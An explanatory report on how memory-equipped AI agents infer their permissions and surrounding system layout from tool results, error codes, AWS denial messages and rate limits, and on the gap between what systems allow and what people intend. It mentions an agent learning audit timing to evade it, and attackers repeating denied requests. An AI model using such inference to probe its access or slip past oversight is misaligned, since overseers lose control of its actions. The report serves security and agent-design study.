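# How AI agents can infer permissions and system layout from remembered tool results

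## Agent memory and access control: the background

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, for example to read files, run commands or query a database. It chooses each step based on the result of the last one. Many agents now keep records of this work from one day to the next, including refusals, error messages and file names as well as useful output. An agent can infer from these details what it is allowed to do and how the system around it is laid out.

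Suppose a maintenance agent tidies a company's servers every night. In the first week, it tries to list a folder named payroll-archive and gets "permission denied". In the second, it requests usage reports too fast, and the reporting service makes it wait sixty seconds. In the third, a backup check fails, and the error message includes the name of a machine, backup-02, that nobody had mentioned to the agent. Each result is trivial alone, but if the agent still has all three at the end of the month, it can infer that its account cannot list payroll-archive, roughly how fast it can request usage reports, and that backup-02 exists and there is probably a backup-01.

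An agent's permission map is its set of beliefs about which actions the system will allow on which resources. The refused folder belongs to this map. The agent's layout map is its set of beliefs about the machines, services, files and accounts around it and how they connect, and it includes the server name.

### The tool-call loop

The model inside an agent never touches the servers. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models, sets out the usual arrangement, in which the host (the application that runs the agent) does all the acting:

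1. The host sends the model the conversation so far and a list of tools, with a description of each tool's inputs.
2. The model emits a structured request: the name of a tool and the arguments for it, say "list folder" and "payroll-archive".
3. The host runs the operation.
4. The host adds whatever came back to the conversation and sends the whole conversation to the model again.
5. The model emits another request, or it stops and the loop ends.

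A host can also decline to run a request. For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic's servers act as the host and run the operation.

Step 4 returns the tool result, which can be an error message. The model never receives the code behind a tool. It has only the tool's description, its own instructions and the results, so once work has begun it learns about the system mainly from the results. Error messages can reveal a lot about the system, partly because developers want them to be informative. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* advises developers to say what went wrong and what to try next, instead of returning a bare message like "failed". Its example is a rate-limit error that includes the waiting time. This is sound engineering, since an agent that knows why a call failed can recover without guessing.

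An agent's record of what went wrong is incomplete because some failures never reach the model. In the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, the model receives tool errors as results it reads, while protocol errors pass only between the programs, according to the protocol's *Errors* page.

A failure can also be either a denial or a fault. In a denial, a rule forbids the action, while in a fault, the rules permit the action but it fails for a technical reason. The payroll folder produced a denial, and the broken backup check produced a fault.

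### Four kinds of memory

Language models are stateless, so nothing carries over from one call to the next unless the host supplies it again. Agents work around this by storing text. The common vocabulary for this stored memory comes from *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), whose CoALA framework divides memory into working, episodic, semantic and procedural types.

Working memory holds the information an agent is using for its current decision. In most agents, this is the context, the text that the model receives with each call. The folder listing that the maintenance agent requested a minute ago is in its context, and it is lost when the session ends unless something copies it elsewhere.

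Episodic memory stores past experience as events. For the maintenance agent, an entry might read "3 March, 02:14, list payroll-archive, permission denied". *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, traces the idea to the psychologist Endel Tulving, who distinguished memory for events from memory for facts in 1972. According to the survey, an agent's episodic record contains conversation turns, tool calls with their outputs, and the timestamps that order them. The typical problem is that the record accumulates without control and includes private material.

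Semantic memory stores facts, such as "this account cannot open payroll-archive", without the occasion on which the agent learned them. Agents often learn such facts from failures. CoALA gives an example from Reflexion, a system in which a language model reflects on failed attempts at a task and stores the lesson, in one case "there is no dishwasher in kitchen". An agent that is denied access to a folder can store that fact in the same way, adding an entry to its map of permissions.

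Procedural memory is knowledge of how to do things. Some of it is implicit in the model's weights, and some is in the agent's code. If the maintenance agent saves a script that pauses sixty seconds between batches of reports, it has turned the rate limit from week two into a procedure. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* describes writing to procedural memory as significantly riskier than writing to the other two long-term stores, because it can easily introduce bugs or let an agent subvert its designers' intentions.

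The boundaries between these stores are not firm, because reflection turns episodes into facts and skills. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) treats this process as the basis on which agents improve from their own history. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) accepts CoALA as the standard reference but objects that it names semantic and episodic memory separately without giving them different rules for updating or forgetting. The objection has some force here, because "the file system denied me access on 3 March" stays true, whereas "this account cannot open payroll-archive" becomes false when an administrator changes the setting. A rival scheme, in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), sorts memory by function into factual, experiential and working memory.

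The labels matter less here than the fact that old results can influence new actions. Hu and colleagues write an agent's choice as a = π(o, m, Q), where the agent's policy (π) selects an action (a) based on the present observation (o), what the agent retrieves from memory (m), and the task (Q). Without m, a refusal from three weeks ago has no obvious way to affect tonight's decision. In this report, "memory record" means anything kept from earlier work that the agent can read later, whether a log, note, summary or stored procedure.

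### Subjects, actions and resources

Access control is the part of computer security that determines which subjects may take which actions on which resources. A subject can be a person, a program or an agent, and actions include reading and deleting. Older papers call a resource an object.

Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, arranged these in a grid, the access matrix. Each row stands for a subject (Lampson's word was "domain"), each column for an object, and each cell lists the actions that this subject may take on that object. A piece of the matrix for the maintenance agent's company could look like this:

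| | System logs | Payroll archive | Usage reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance agent | read, delete | none | read |
| Payroll clerk | none | read, write | none |
| Administrator | read, delete | read | read, write |

When a subject tries to read a file, the program in charge of files looks up the cell for that subject and file and refuses if "read" is missing from it. The check depends on knowing who is asking, so in Lampson's design the system attaches the subject's identity to each request, and the subject cannot forge it. Real systems seldom store the whole grid, because most cells are empty. They keep a list of permissions with each subject, or a list of permitted subjects with each resource.

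An agent normally sees none of this. It learns the outcome for one cell at a time, when it tries something. A permission map is in effect its attempt to reconstruct its own row from those outcomes.

A system needs a component that consults the matrix on every access. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force on computers shared by users with different clearances, named this component the reference monitor. It checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of what the program's user may do. The checking mechanism must be tamper-proof, run on every reference, and be small enough to analyse and test completely. Existing machines did badly by this standard. On one Honeywell computer, the hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check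 suspended, even when it was working on a user's behalf. The operating system also contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test in full.

An agent's host is the natural place for the monitor because every tool call passes through it. In *The Agent Access Model*, a 2026 paper from the network company Cloudflare, Silverlock adds the network as a second checkpoint, since even perfect control over tool calls achieves little if the agent can open its own internet connection. Silverlock leaves the prompt out of enforcement. An instruction like "do not access production" expresses what people want, but a model can ignore it or follow text that contradicts it.

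*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, by Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), gave the standard answer to how much each row should contain. Under its principle of least privilege, every program and user "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason was that an accident or error can then do harm only within the permissions the program holds. They compared the principle to the military rule of "need to know". Silverlock applies it to agents by tying permissions to a single task, so that an agent might be allowed only to read three named tables for the next ten minutes.

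### The enforced boundary and the intended boundary

So far "may" has meant either that the system will let an action through or that the people responsible want the agent to take it. The enforced boundary is the limit of what the system lets the agent do, and the intended boundary is the limit of what those people want it to do. Saltzer and Schroeder considered both. They defined "unauthorized" use as use contrary to the desire of the person who controls the information, and added that it may "possibly" also break the constraints that the system supposedly enforces.

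The two lines ought to coincide, and often they don't:

| | The system allows it | The system blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| People want it | The agent deletes old logs, as its job requires | The agent cannot read a new log folder that nobody added to its permissions |
| People do not want it | The agent could delete the backups, because its account has broad rights | The agent cannot open the payroll archive |

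Ordinary administration fills both mismatched cells. The lower left cell holds broad permissions that developers grant for convenience, which Amazon Web Services' guidance *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* lists as a common mistake with agents. The upper right cell comes from permissions that lag behind the work. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that a mistake that refuses access is soon noticed because somebody cannot do their job, while one that allows access may go unnoticed in normal use. The lower left cell is therefore likely to be the fuller of the two in a system that has run for some years.

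If a call succeeds, the action belongs in the left column, and if it is denied, the action belongs in the right column. Neither result settles the row, because the mechanism that produced it applies the rules without information about what anyone wants. For example, if the maintenance agent's account permits two hundred operations and its job needs twelve, any of the two hundred will succeed, so success does not show that an operation is one of the twelve or that it was authorised.

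A denial is slightly better evidence about intentions, but it is also ambiguous. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended that systems refuse access by default, and under that policy a denial can mean either that somebody decided against the action or that nobody thought about it. Both people and agents misread denials. AWS warns developers to check whether the access was legitimate before widening an agent's permissions in response to access errors, and Silverlock notes that an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine. To learn about the rows, an agent needs other evidence, which can come from its instructions, the reason given for a refusal (if there is one), or the person in charge.

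Memory makes the gap easier to miss. *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (DeChant, 2025) describes a household robot that watches its owner go to the neighbour's apartment for sugar. Later the owner asks for cookies, and the robot goes next door to get them. It remembers the trip and the sugar, but it missed that the owner had asked the neighbour and the neighbour had agreed. A log of successful tool calls can mislead an agent in the same way, because it shows that an operation ran but may omit that an administrator had approved it for that night only. Overreach is any action outside the intended boundary, whether by mistake or on purpose, and the robot's was a mistake.

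A remembered success may stop being an accurate guide to what the system allows. Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to be sceptical of any system that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier authority check, because the authority may have changed since. An agent's memory is less dangerous than a remembered check as long as the host still checks each call, because an outdated belief then leads only to a failed attempt or a missed opportunity, but if the host does not check, the agent's belief is the only remaining control.

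### Situational awareness

The worry that agents could learn too much about their surroundings from their own records originated in an argument published in January 2025 by DeChant, a computer scientist at Columbia University. DeChant starts from the point that language models have a great deal of general knowledge from training but understand little about their particular circumstances beyond what the prompt provides. Researchers call a model's knowledge of those circumstances, such as where it runs and who operates it, "situational awareness", though some use the term more narrowly for knowing whether a test is under way. DeChant argues that a model without episodic memory has "only a very limited form of situational awareness", because it doesn't know what it has done, which environments it has seen or which tasks it has finished. A model with such memory can build up a picture of the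 people it deals with, the work it does and its own limits. DeChant adds that some of this knowledge can only come from recalling one's own successes and failures.

The last step is the strongest. The maintenance agent, for example, could read the entire public internet without learning that its account can't access payroll-archive. DeChant makes the related but more hopeful point that an agent's own history is the easiest kind of information to withhold from it, because nobody else publishes it.

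The claim about models without memory seems too strong. An administrator can describe the servers fully in the prompt, and the agent then knows its surroundings well without remembering any episode. A long session also gives it a history to reason from. DeChant doubted that long contexts could replace memory because of their cost, because agents may one day run for decades, and because performance degrades as the context grows. The paper is an argument and reports no experiment of its own. The closest it comes to data is an earlier test in which GPT-4, under pressure to act illegally in a simulation, deceived about three times as often with a text scratchpad as without one. That test measured deception within one task, so it offers little guidance on what an agent learns about a system over weeks.

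The premise that agents would soon have such memories has proved correct. DeChant wrote that most models had little ability to store a record of what they do, but by November 2026 Anthropic listed a memory tool, alongside the shell and the text editor, among the standard tools that its models train on. Researchers have also begun to divide the concern into measurable parts. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) distinguishes how often retrieval gives an agent risky material, which can include the agent's own past actions, from how often the agent then uses it unsafely.

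DeChant fears that better awareness would help a misaligned agent, or one in the wrong hands, for instance by letting it learn when safety audits tend to happen and evade them. In response, the paper proposes four design principles, chiefly to keep memories readable and under the user's control. But DeChant also hopes that an agent that knows its situation will do its job better. The maintenance agent, for example, would remember the refusal and leave payroll-archive alone or, if the job required it, ask the administrator. It would also space out its report requests. DeChant suggests that users could add records of undesirable actions, so that an agent recognises when it is starting to repeat one.

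The hope and the fear both depend on the same records, and more accurate records do not by themselves favour either. The hope will come true only if the agent treats a denial as a reason to stop or ask, and also holds back in the lower left cell of the table, where it will never receive a denial.

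## What a single tool result reveals

An agent can treat a denial as a reason to stop only if it recognises the denial, and error messages often make that difficult. The maintenance agent got back "permission denied" for payroll-archive. This could mean that the folder exists but is off limits to the agent's account, that a rule blocks every path containing "payroll" on a server that has no such folder, or that the agent is supposed to read the folder but somebody misconfigured it.

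A result supports a claim to the extent that the result would have been less likely if the claim were false. For the claim that some resource exists, Bayes' rule gives

odds after the result = odds before × P(result | it exists) / P(result | it does not exist)

The fraction depends on things that the agent usually cannot see, above all the order in which the system makes its checks.

### Rules and resources

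If the system looks for the folder before checking permission, a missing folder produces "not found", so "permission denied" means the folder exists. If the system instead compares the requested path with a list of forbidden patterns before it looks on the disk, it returns the same denial whether or not the folder exists. The probability of a denial is then 1 in both cases, so the ratio is also 1. The agent learns that a rule forbids the path, but it should not change its belief about whether the folder exists.

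A "permission denied" result shows that a file exists if the operating system found the file before refusing to open it, but not if a policy engine refused because the path matched a sensitive pattern. Chinaei's *Causality Laundering* (2026), a paper on how denials can give information away, describes a policy engine that blocks an agent from reading /etc/shadow, the file in which Linux keeps scrambled passwords, because of such a match. Chinaei argues that the agent can still infer that the file exists if the stated reason is "permission denied" and not "file not found". But the engine only compared the path with a pattern, so it would have returned the same denial on a machine without the file. The agent would probably be right about /etc/shadow, but only because it already knew that almost every Linux machine has one.

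The paper's broader point still holds, since a denial always reveals something about the rules. Chinaei also considers a blocked request for a salary record, where a stated reason could reveal the record's category of sensitive data. A rule can also be indirect evidence that a resource exists. An administrator who forbids "payroll-archive-2019" by name probably has such a folder, but a stock pattern covering every file ending in ".key" would be in the rules whether or not the server held any keys.

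### Web status codes

Many tools reach their services over the web, where every response carries a three-digit status code. RFC 9110, an internet technical standard published by the RFC Editor, contains the current definitions of these codes.

Despite its name, status 401 ("Unauthorized") means that the request lacked valid credentials. The server must include a header showing what kind it accepts, so an agent that receives a 401 learns how the service checks identity and that any credentials it sent did not work. It learns very little about what its account may do, because a fault such as an expired login token can produce a 401 even for something the agent does every day.

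Status 403, "Forbidden", is closer to a true denial. The server understood the request and refuses to carry it out. MDN's *403 Forbidden*, a reference page for web developers, states that logging in again makes no difference, but RFC 9110 allows clients to try again with different credentials. It tells them not to repeat the request automatically with the same ones, and warns that the reason for the refusal may be unrelated to credentials. The server may also add an explanation. In MDN's example, a client asks to delete user 123 and gets back "Deleting users requires the 'admin' role." An agent that read this would learn that it lacks the admin role and that the role permits deleting users. It would not learn whether user 123 exists, because the server may have checked the role before looking for the user.

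Status 404, "Not Found", is the least reliable of the three as evidence. RFC 9110 defines it to mean that the server either did not find the resource or "is not willing to disclose that one exists". The standard lets a server return 404 instead of 403 to hide a forbidden resource. A 404 can also result from a mistyped address, and it does not indicate whether the absence is temporary or permanent. Status 410 is preferred for a resource that is permanently gone. An agent that treats every 404 as proof that a resource does not exist could report a hidden file as lost or create a duplicate of something that already exists.

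An agent can easily mistake a description of the system for a permission when it receives a less familiar code, 405. This code means that the resource does not support the requested method, such as deletion, and the server must list the methods that the resource does support. That list describes only the resource, so the agent's account may have the right to use all of those methods or none.

### Amazon's denial messages

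Amazon S3, the file storage service of AWS, keeps files, which it calls objects, in containers called buckets. A program can ask for an object's details without fetching the object. If the object doesn't exist, a caller with permission to list the bucket gets a 404, while a caller without that permission gets a 403, according to AWS's *HeadObject*. AWS re:Post's *Why Does S3 Return 403 Instead of 404* explains that when a caller may not list the bucket, S3 cannot reveal whether the object is missing or the caller just lacks access to it.

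A 404 from an existing bucket shows that the object is missing and that the account can list the bucket. A 403 is less informative, because an account without listing permission also gets one when the object is missing. Suppose the maintenance agent reads a usage report from a bucket every morning, has no listing permission, and one day asks before the report is ready. It gets a 403 even though its access hasn't changed, and could easily conclude, wrongly, that somebody has withdrawn it. This kind of request returns no message body on failure, so the agent has only the status code to go on. Asking about a whole bucket is no clearer, since, according to AWS's *HeadBucket*, a missing bucket and a missing permission both lead to a generic 400, 403 or 404.

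S3 also returns 403 for problems that the caller can fix without new permissions. AWS's *Troubleshoot access denied (403 Forbidden) errors in Amazon S3* includes the case of a bucket whose owner makes the requester pay, where S3 refuses any request that lacks the parameter accepting the charge. In another case, a bucket blocks uploads that use one form of encryption, and S3 returns an error message asking the caller to choose a different one. The caller can legitimately do so, because the rule restricts only the form of encryption. An agent that gave up after every 403 would therefore abandon some permitted work, but it should have authority to spend its employer's money before it accepts a charge.

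When AWS does explain a denial, the wording can help an agent tell whether somebody decided against the action or nobody thought about it, which most errors don't reveal. AWS's *Troubleshoot access denied error messages* separates explicit denials, in which a policy contains a statement against the action, from implicit ones, in which no policy allows or forbids the action and AWS refuses it by default. The message for an explicit denial contains a phrase such as "with an explicit deny in a service control policy" (a service control policy is a rule that an organisation sets across its accounts). The message for an implicit denial contains "because no", followed by the type of policy and the action it fails to allow.

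An AWS denial message gives more detail than most systems offer, but it is still an imperfect guide to intentions. An administrator can deliberately make S3 ignore permission lists that open files to the public, yet AWS classes the resulting denials as implicit, so the message looks as if nobody had ever granted access. Conversely, an explicit denial can look like a decision about this agent's job when the company has simply forbidden a whole family of actions across all its accounts. If several types of policy deny the same request, AWS includes only one of them in the message, so the agent may still be blocked after an administrator changes that policy.

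The messages reveal system layout as well as permissions. Most include the caller's full identifier, with the account number, along with the action, and many add the resource. In January 2026, AWS (2026) announced that they would also include the identifier of the policy responsible if the caller belongs to the same account or organisation. Classmethod's *I Checked the Conditions Under Which the Policy ARN Is Displayed* (2026) reports that S3 followed in August. In an example from AWS's *Enhanced access denied error messages with policy ARNs*, a developer works in account 123456789012, and the identifier of the policy that blocks the developer contains a different account number, 987654321098, and a code for the organisation. One failed request thus reveals an account that the developer may not have known about. AWS limits the disclosure by leaving out the policy's contents and giving callers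 from outside the organisation only a generic "Access Denied". But a company's own agent usually works inside the organisation, so it gets the detailed message.

### Unix file errors

Programs that work with files on Linux and other Unix-like systems get short error codes, which commands usually print as a phrase. Four of them matter most here:

| Error | What it supports | What it does not show | What else could explain it |
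|---|---|---|---|
| EACCES, "permission denied" | The account lacks a permission on the file or on a folder above it | That the file exists, unless the account can search the folder containing it | A security module or sandbox with its own rules |
| EPERM, "operation not permitted" | The operation needs ownership or a special privilege | That the account cannot read the file | A sandbox that blocks this type of operation, or a flag that protects the file from changes |
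| ENOENT, "no such file or directory" | The system looked and found nothing at that path | Which part of the path is missing | A typing error, or a container that holds only some of the machine's files |
| EROFS, "read-only file system" | This part of the file system accepts no changes | That the account lacks write permission of its own | A deliberate setting, or a disk problem |

The rule-versus-resource principle also applies within a single error code, EACCES. Unix follows a path one folder at a time, and the account needs permission to search each folder on the way. If the account cannot search the folder that holds the file, the system returns EACCES whether or not the file exists. If the account can search it, then under the ordinary permission rules an attempt to read a missing file returns ENOENT, so EACCES means that the file exists. If the maintenance agent opens the folders next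 to payroll-archive every night, it has permission to search the folder that contains them. So if the refusal came from the file system, payroll-archive exists.

EROFS, the "Read-only file system" error, can result from a deliberate restriction or a fault. Developers often make an agent's source code or system folders read-only on purpose, but Linux can also switch a disk to read-only after it detects damage that somebody needs to repair. The agent gets the same message in both cases, and so would an administrator's account.

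### Rate limits

Services commonly limit how often a client may call them and answer calls over the limit with status 429, "Too Many Requests", which may include a Retry-After header giving the time to wait. RFC 9110 describes the same header for status 503, which means the server is overloaded or down for maintenance. The maintenance agent can tell from its sixty-second wait when to try again, but not how many reports it can request per minute, because a limit of ten requests a minute and a limit of a thousand a day can both end in a sixty-second wait.

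*RateLimit header fields for HTTP* (Polli, Martinez and Miller, 2026), a draft standard, proposes two headers that give a client's quota. RateLimit-Policy contains the standing rule. In one example, it lists a "burst" policy with q=100 and w=60 and a "daily" policy with q=1000 and w=86400, where q is the quota and w is the window in seconds. That allows 100 requests a minute and 1,000 a day, so a client running at the full burst rate would use up its daily quota in about ten minutes. RateLimit contains the current state. For example, r=50 with t=30 means that 50 units remain for the next 30 seconds. The units are requests by default, but a service can count bytes or simultaneous requests instead. If the response also includes a Retry-After header, that header takes precedence.

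These numbers don't show what a client is permitted to do. Polli and colleagues place authorisation outside the scope of their headers, and a client with 50 requests left may not be allowed to make a particular request. They also forbid clients to assume that a request will be served because quota remains, since the server can lower the quota at any time or apply other criteria. A 429 doesn't show whether a request is permitted either if the service counts requests before it checks rights, because forbidden and permitted requests then get the same response.

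A 429 normally means that the agent has exceeded a limit and can reasonably wait and try again. The draft also defines an "abnormal usage" error, which a server can send with the same status when it detects a pattern that suggests unintentional or malicious behaviour. An agent that receives this error has probably done something that its operator would want to know about, and ought to take it seriously.

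Quota headers can also reveal parts of the system's layout. A service may divide its capacity by user, application or resource, and a header can include a key that identifies the division. If the remaining quota falls faster than the client's own requests can account for, other clients may be sharing it, or, as Polli and colleagues point out, an intermediary may be resending requests. They advise servers not to give untrusted parties capacity information that could be used to overload the server. An agent can remember these headers only if the tool returns them along with the response body.

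### Paths, names, versions and certificates

Error messages and ordinary output often contain incidental details about the machines that produced them. A path such as /home/myprog/config shows that a program expects a folder there and, by Unix convention, that there is probably a user account called myprog. If the program runs in a container, the path may be meaningful only inside it. The folder may not exist, since programs often print a path because they couldn't find it.

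A machine's name has a similar weakness. The name backup-02, from the failed backup check, shows only that some program or settings file refers to a machine by that name. The machine may have been running but faulty that night, or an administrator may have retired it in the spring and forgotten to update the check. The agent can only guess from the numbering that backup-01 exists. That is a good guess at most companies, but the agent should keep it separate from names it has seen.

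Web responses contain names and versions too. According to RFC 9110, the Server and Via headers often reveal what software the sender runs. Via lists the intermediaries that a message has passed through, but the standard lets a firewall's proxy replace sensitive machine names with pseudonyms, so a name there may not belong to a real machine. The Server header may describe a proxy rather than the machine behind it. Version numbers are weak evidence of security flaws because suppliers often fix old versions without changing the number. RFC 9110 also suggests that hiding version numbers achieves little, since attackers tend to try every known hole regardless of version. In everyday work, an agent can use a backup program's version to tell which options it accepts.

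When a program opens an encrypted connection, the server presents a certificate that lists the host names it covers, its issuer and its expiry date. If the program can't verify the certificate, the error message often includes some of these details. A certificate that covers both reports.example.com and payroll.example.com suggests that the same people run both services, but it doesn't show that the services share a machine or that both are running. An issuer that browsers don't recognise may mean that the company issues its own certificates or that something is intercepting the connection. An expired certificate is a fault that doesn't change the agent's permissions.

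All these details belong on the layout map. A server's name is no evidence that the agent's account can log in there, let alone that anyone wants the agent to.

### Verbose errors

MITRE's public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses includes error messages that reveal sensitive information about a program's environment, users or data (*CWE-209*). These messages can come from the program's own code or from the software around it, such as a language interpreter, in which case the programmer does not directly control their contents.

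In one of MITRE's examples, a script checks for a user's settings file and, if there is none, prints the full path followed by "does not exist". The reader learns where the settings are stored, that each file is named after its user, and, because the script checked before printing the message, that this user has no file. In another example, a failed database connection prints the location of the file to check for credentials. In a third, the program logs a failed database query, which exposes table and column names. The real cases that MITRE lists include a mail server that revealed a password in an error message.

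MITRE advises developers to limit error messages to what is useful to the intended audience, making them neither so cryptic that they confuse users nor so detailed that they reveal more than intended. It also warns against inconsistent messages, which could let an outsider work out whether a user account exists. The same warning applies to hiding a resource behind a 404, which works only if the response looks the same as the one for a missing resource. Developers should put the details they need in logs, provided they consider who can read them.

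This advice assumes that outside users get the short message and developers read the log. An agent doesn't fit this division well, because it receives the message as a client but is often also expected to fix the problem, and whatever it keeps becomes a log it can read later.

Developers still have good reasons to want the detail. AWS explains that somebody blocked by a service control policy used to have to review all such policies in the organisation, work out which ones applied to the account, and evaluate each of them. With the policy's identifier, they need only look up one. The identifier also gives the team that needs access and the team that manages it a common reference, and lets administrators confirm that a control is working. RFC 9110, the HTTP standard, similarly recommends that servers explain most errors and indicate whether the condition is temporary or permanent. For agents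 in particular, error messages that include the policy's identifier but not its contents seem a sensible compromise. The maintenance agent could pass the identifier to an administrator, who can look up the rule, without itself learning which conditions would let it through.

### When a denial looks like a fault

Several of these errors make it hard to tell a denial from a fault. When a resource is hidden, the denial looks like a missing-file error, and a report that is late arriving in S3 looks like one the agent isn't allowed to read. The host can make the difference even harder to see, even when the host itself made the decision.

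Lian, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *From Denial to Detour*, read the source code of three hosts and found that none gives the model a marker to show that a rule caused a refusal. In the OpenAI Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, a safety check can reject a tool call with a message, which the toolkit returns as the call's output through the same code that returns tool errors. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, reports policy denials in the same form as any failed execution. It has a separate internal error type for policy violations but doesn't show it to the model. Codex CLI, OpenAI's equivalent, reports a blocked call to the model as an ordinary tool error.

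The OpenAI toolkit also drops the flag that Model Context Protocol tools can use to mark a result as an error, and passes on only the text. Restoring the flag would show that a result was an error, but not whether the error was a denial or a fault.

Lian and colleagues illustrate the possible outcomes with a request to move a customer file. If the request succeeds, the model receives a sentence confirming the move. If there is a fault, it receives a sentence about a temporary storage problem, and if the request is denied, it receives one stating that the organisation's policy forbids the move. All three arrive as the same kind of message and differ only in wording.

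The wording of a tool result is often enough to tell a denial from a fault. A message that begins "Denied by organization policy" is hard to misread, and the nine models that Lian and colleagues tested responded differently to denials and faults when the text made the reason plain and offered no other advice. But the distinction depends entirely on whoever wrote the text. A developer may have written "operation failed" for every kind of failure. Gemini CLI and Codex CLI also let policy writers add free text to a denial, and some use it to suggest another way of doing the task, which is the sort of advice that normally follows a fault.

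Where the decision was made also matters. If the host refused the call, it has a reliable record of the reason and could pass that reason on. If the tool or a remote service refused, the host may have only the text that the model receives. It might also have a status code, but neither the host nor the agent could determine from an S3 403 alone whether the maintenance agent had lost its access or the morning's report was late.

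## How separate results combine into a map

A month of tool results can show much more than any single result, because each one rules out some of the possible permission policies. An agent can therefore build a permission map by elimination, starting with every policy that could be in force and removing those that contradict a recorded result.

### Five folders

Suppose the agent's account has one of four levels of access (none, read, write or admin) to each of five folders. Each level includes the ones before it, and deleting a file counts as writing to its folder. That makes 4⁵ = 1,024 possible policies. If all are equally likely at the start, identifying the right one takes 10 bits of information, since each bit halves the possibilities.

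The agent has one result for each of four folders and none for the fifth:

| Folder | Record | Levels still possible | Number left |
|---|---|---|---|
| payroll-archive | Read denied | none | 1 |
| system-logs | Write succeeded | write, admin | 2 |
| usage-reports | Write denied | none, read | 2 |
| backup-reports | Read succeeded | read, write, admin | 3 |
| log-archive | Nothing | none, read, write, admin | 4 |

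Multiplying the last column gives 1 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 48 policies that are still possible. The agent has gained log₂(1,024 / 48), or about 4.4 bits of information, and would need another 5.6 to know the policy exactly.

The denied read contributed 2 bits because it left one level out of four, while the successful read contributed 0.4. These values depend on the four levels being equally likely at the start. On a server that refuses access by default, where nine folders in ten are closed to the account, a denied read would contribute about 0.15 bits and a successful one about 3.3. But the bits from different folders add up, which is why Chinaei warns that a series of denials can reveal a system's access-control configuration even if each reveals very little.

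Aineto and Scala (2024) formalize elimination in *Action Model Learning with Guarantees*. They study programs that learn when their actions work, but the method carries over to permissions. The surviving hypotheses form a "version space", which a program can represent by its two boundaries instead of listing every member. The pessimistic boundary allows only what every surviving hypothesis allows. In the folder example, that means writing to system-logs, reading backup-reports and nothing else. The optimistic boundary allows whatever at least one survivor allows, which adds read access to usage-reports and admin rights over system-logs, backup-reports and log-archive. The true policy lies between the two. Successes expand the pessimistic boundary and denials shrink the optimistic one. If the boundaries meet, the agent knows the policy.

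Elimination can also rule out every hypothesis. If the agent's records include a successful write to usage-reports in May and a denied one in June, no fixed policy fits both. Aineto and Scala call this a collapse, and treat it as a sign that either the records contain errors or the true answer was never among the hypotheses. For an agent, the cause might be a fault that it recorded as a denial, a call that ran under a different account, or a change that an administrator made in between. The agent may also have wrongly assumed that each access level includes the ones below it, since Unix allows an account to write to a folder that it can't list. An agent that kept only the newer record would discard the evidence that something was wrong.

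### Guessing the fifth folder

Elimination works on each folder separately, so no number of results about the other four folders can rule out any of the four levels for log-archive. To narrow down log-archive's level from those results, the agent needs an assumption that links one folder to another.

If the agent assumes that folders of logs share a level, then log-archive matches system-logs and the agent can delete files there. If it assumes instead that archives share a level, then log-archive matches payroll-archive and the agent cannot even read it. Either assumption leaves 12 policies and adds 2 bits without any new result, and the existing records fit both equally well.

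An agent has to make such guesses because new files keep appearing that no record covers. *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies* (D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool from Amazon Web Services that generalises from logged requests. In the paper's example, teaching assistants fetch plclass/fall/sub/t2/jane.pdf and plclass/fall/grade/h1/luke.zip, and the tool keeps the shared part of the paths and allows plclass/fall/*. A rule that listed only the logged files would fail as soon as a student handed in work under a new name. But the general rule also covers anything later added to that folder, such as next week's exam.

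If the agent wrongly guesses that log-archive is closed, it skips some permitted work or asks an unnecessary question. If it wrongly guesses that the folder is open and the host checks the call, the attempt fails. More harm results when the agent correctly guesses that the system will allow a deletion and deletes something in a folder that nobody wanted it to touch.

### Ambiguous results

An agent can eliminate a possible policy when that policy makes an observed result impossible. Often the policy only makes the result unlikely, so the agent has to adjust its confidence with Bayes' rule instead.

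Suppose an agent gets a 404 for a file that it had given a 0.5 probability of existing. The server always returns a 404 for a missing file, and it also returns one with probability 0.2 to hide an existing file from this account. The odds that the file exists start at 1 to 1, and the 404 multiplies them by 0.2 / 1, which gives 0.2 to 1, or a probability of 0.2 / 1.2 ≈ 0.17. The file probably doesn't exist, but a one-in-six chance that it does is too high to ignore before creating a replacement.

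The starting probability matters as much as the result. If an inventory lists the file and the agent starts with a 0.95 probability that it exists, the same 404 lowers that only to about 0.79. The hiding rate also matters, and the agent usually has to guess it. At a rate of 0.8, the 404 would lower a starting probability of 0.5 only to 0.44.

Repeating the request adds almost no evidence. A server that hides the file today will normally hide it tomorrow, so after the first 404, a second is equally likely whether the file exists or not. An agent that applied the factor of 0.2 again would arrive at 4 per cent and be far too confident. An agent with memory is prone to this error because ten stored entries for the same 404 look like ten pieces of evidence.

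Repeated results can help distinguish a denial from a temporary fault. Suppose a write returns only "operation failed", and that forbidden writes always fail this way while permitted ones do so 5 per cent of the time. Starting from even odds, one failure leaves about a 5 per cent chance that the write is permitted. A second failure on another night lowers this to about 0.25 per cent, provided that the faults are independent. They aren't independent if the disk is full, and the second failure then adds little evidence. A single success would show that the write is permitted, since forbidden writes always fail.

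### Estimating a rate limit

A few results can also reveal numbers that the system never displays. Many services limit calls with a token bucket. The bucket holds up to C tokens and gains r tokens a second until it is full. Each call uses one token, and the service refuses calls while the bucket is empty. A client that starts with a full bucket and calls as fast as it can for t seconds therefore gets

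N = C + r × t

calls accepted. Suppose the maintenance agent's log contains two busy spells, each starting from a full bucket, with 130 calls accepted in 3 seconds and 160 in 6. The extra 3 seconds yielded 30 more calls, so the refill rate is 10 per second. The capacity is then 130 − 30 = 100. One spell would not have been enough, because 130 calls in 3 seconds also fits a bucket of 70 that refills at 20 per second.

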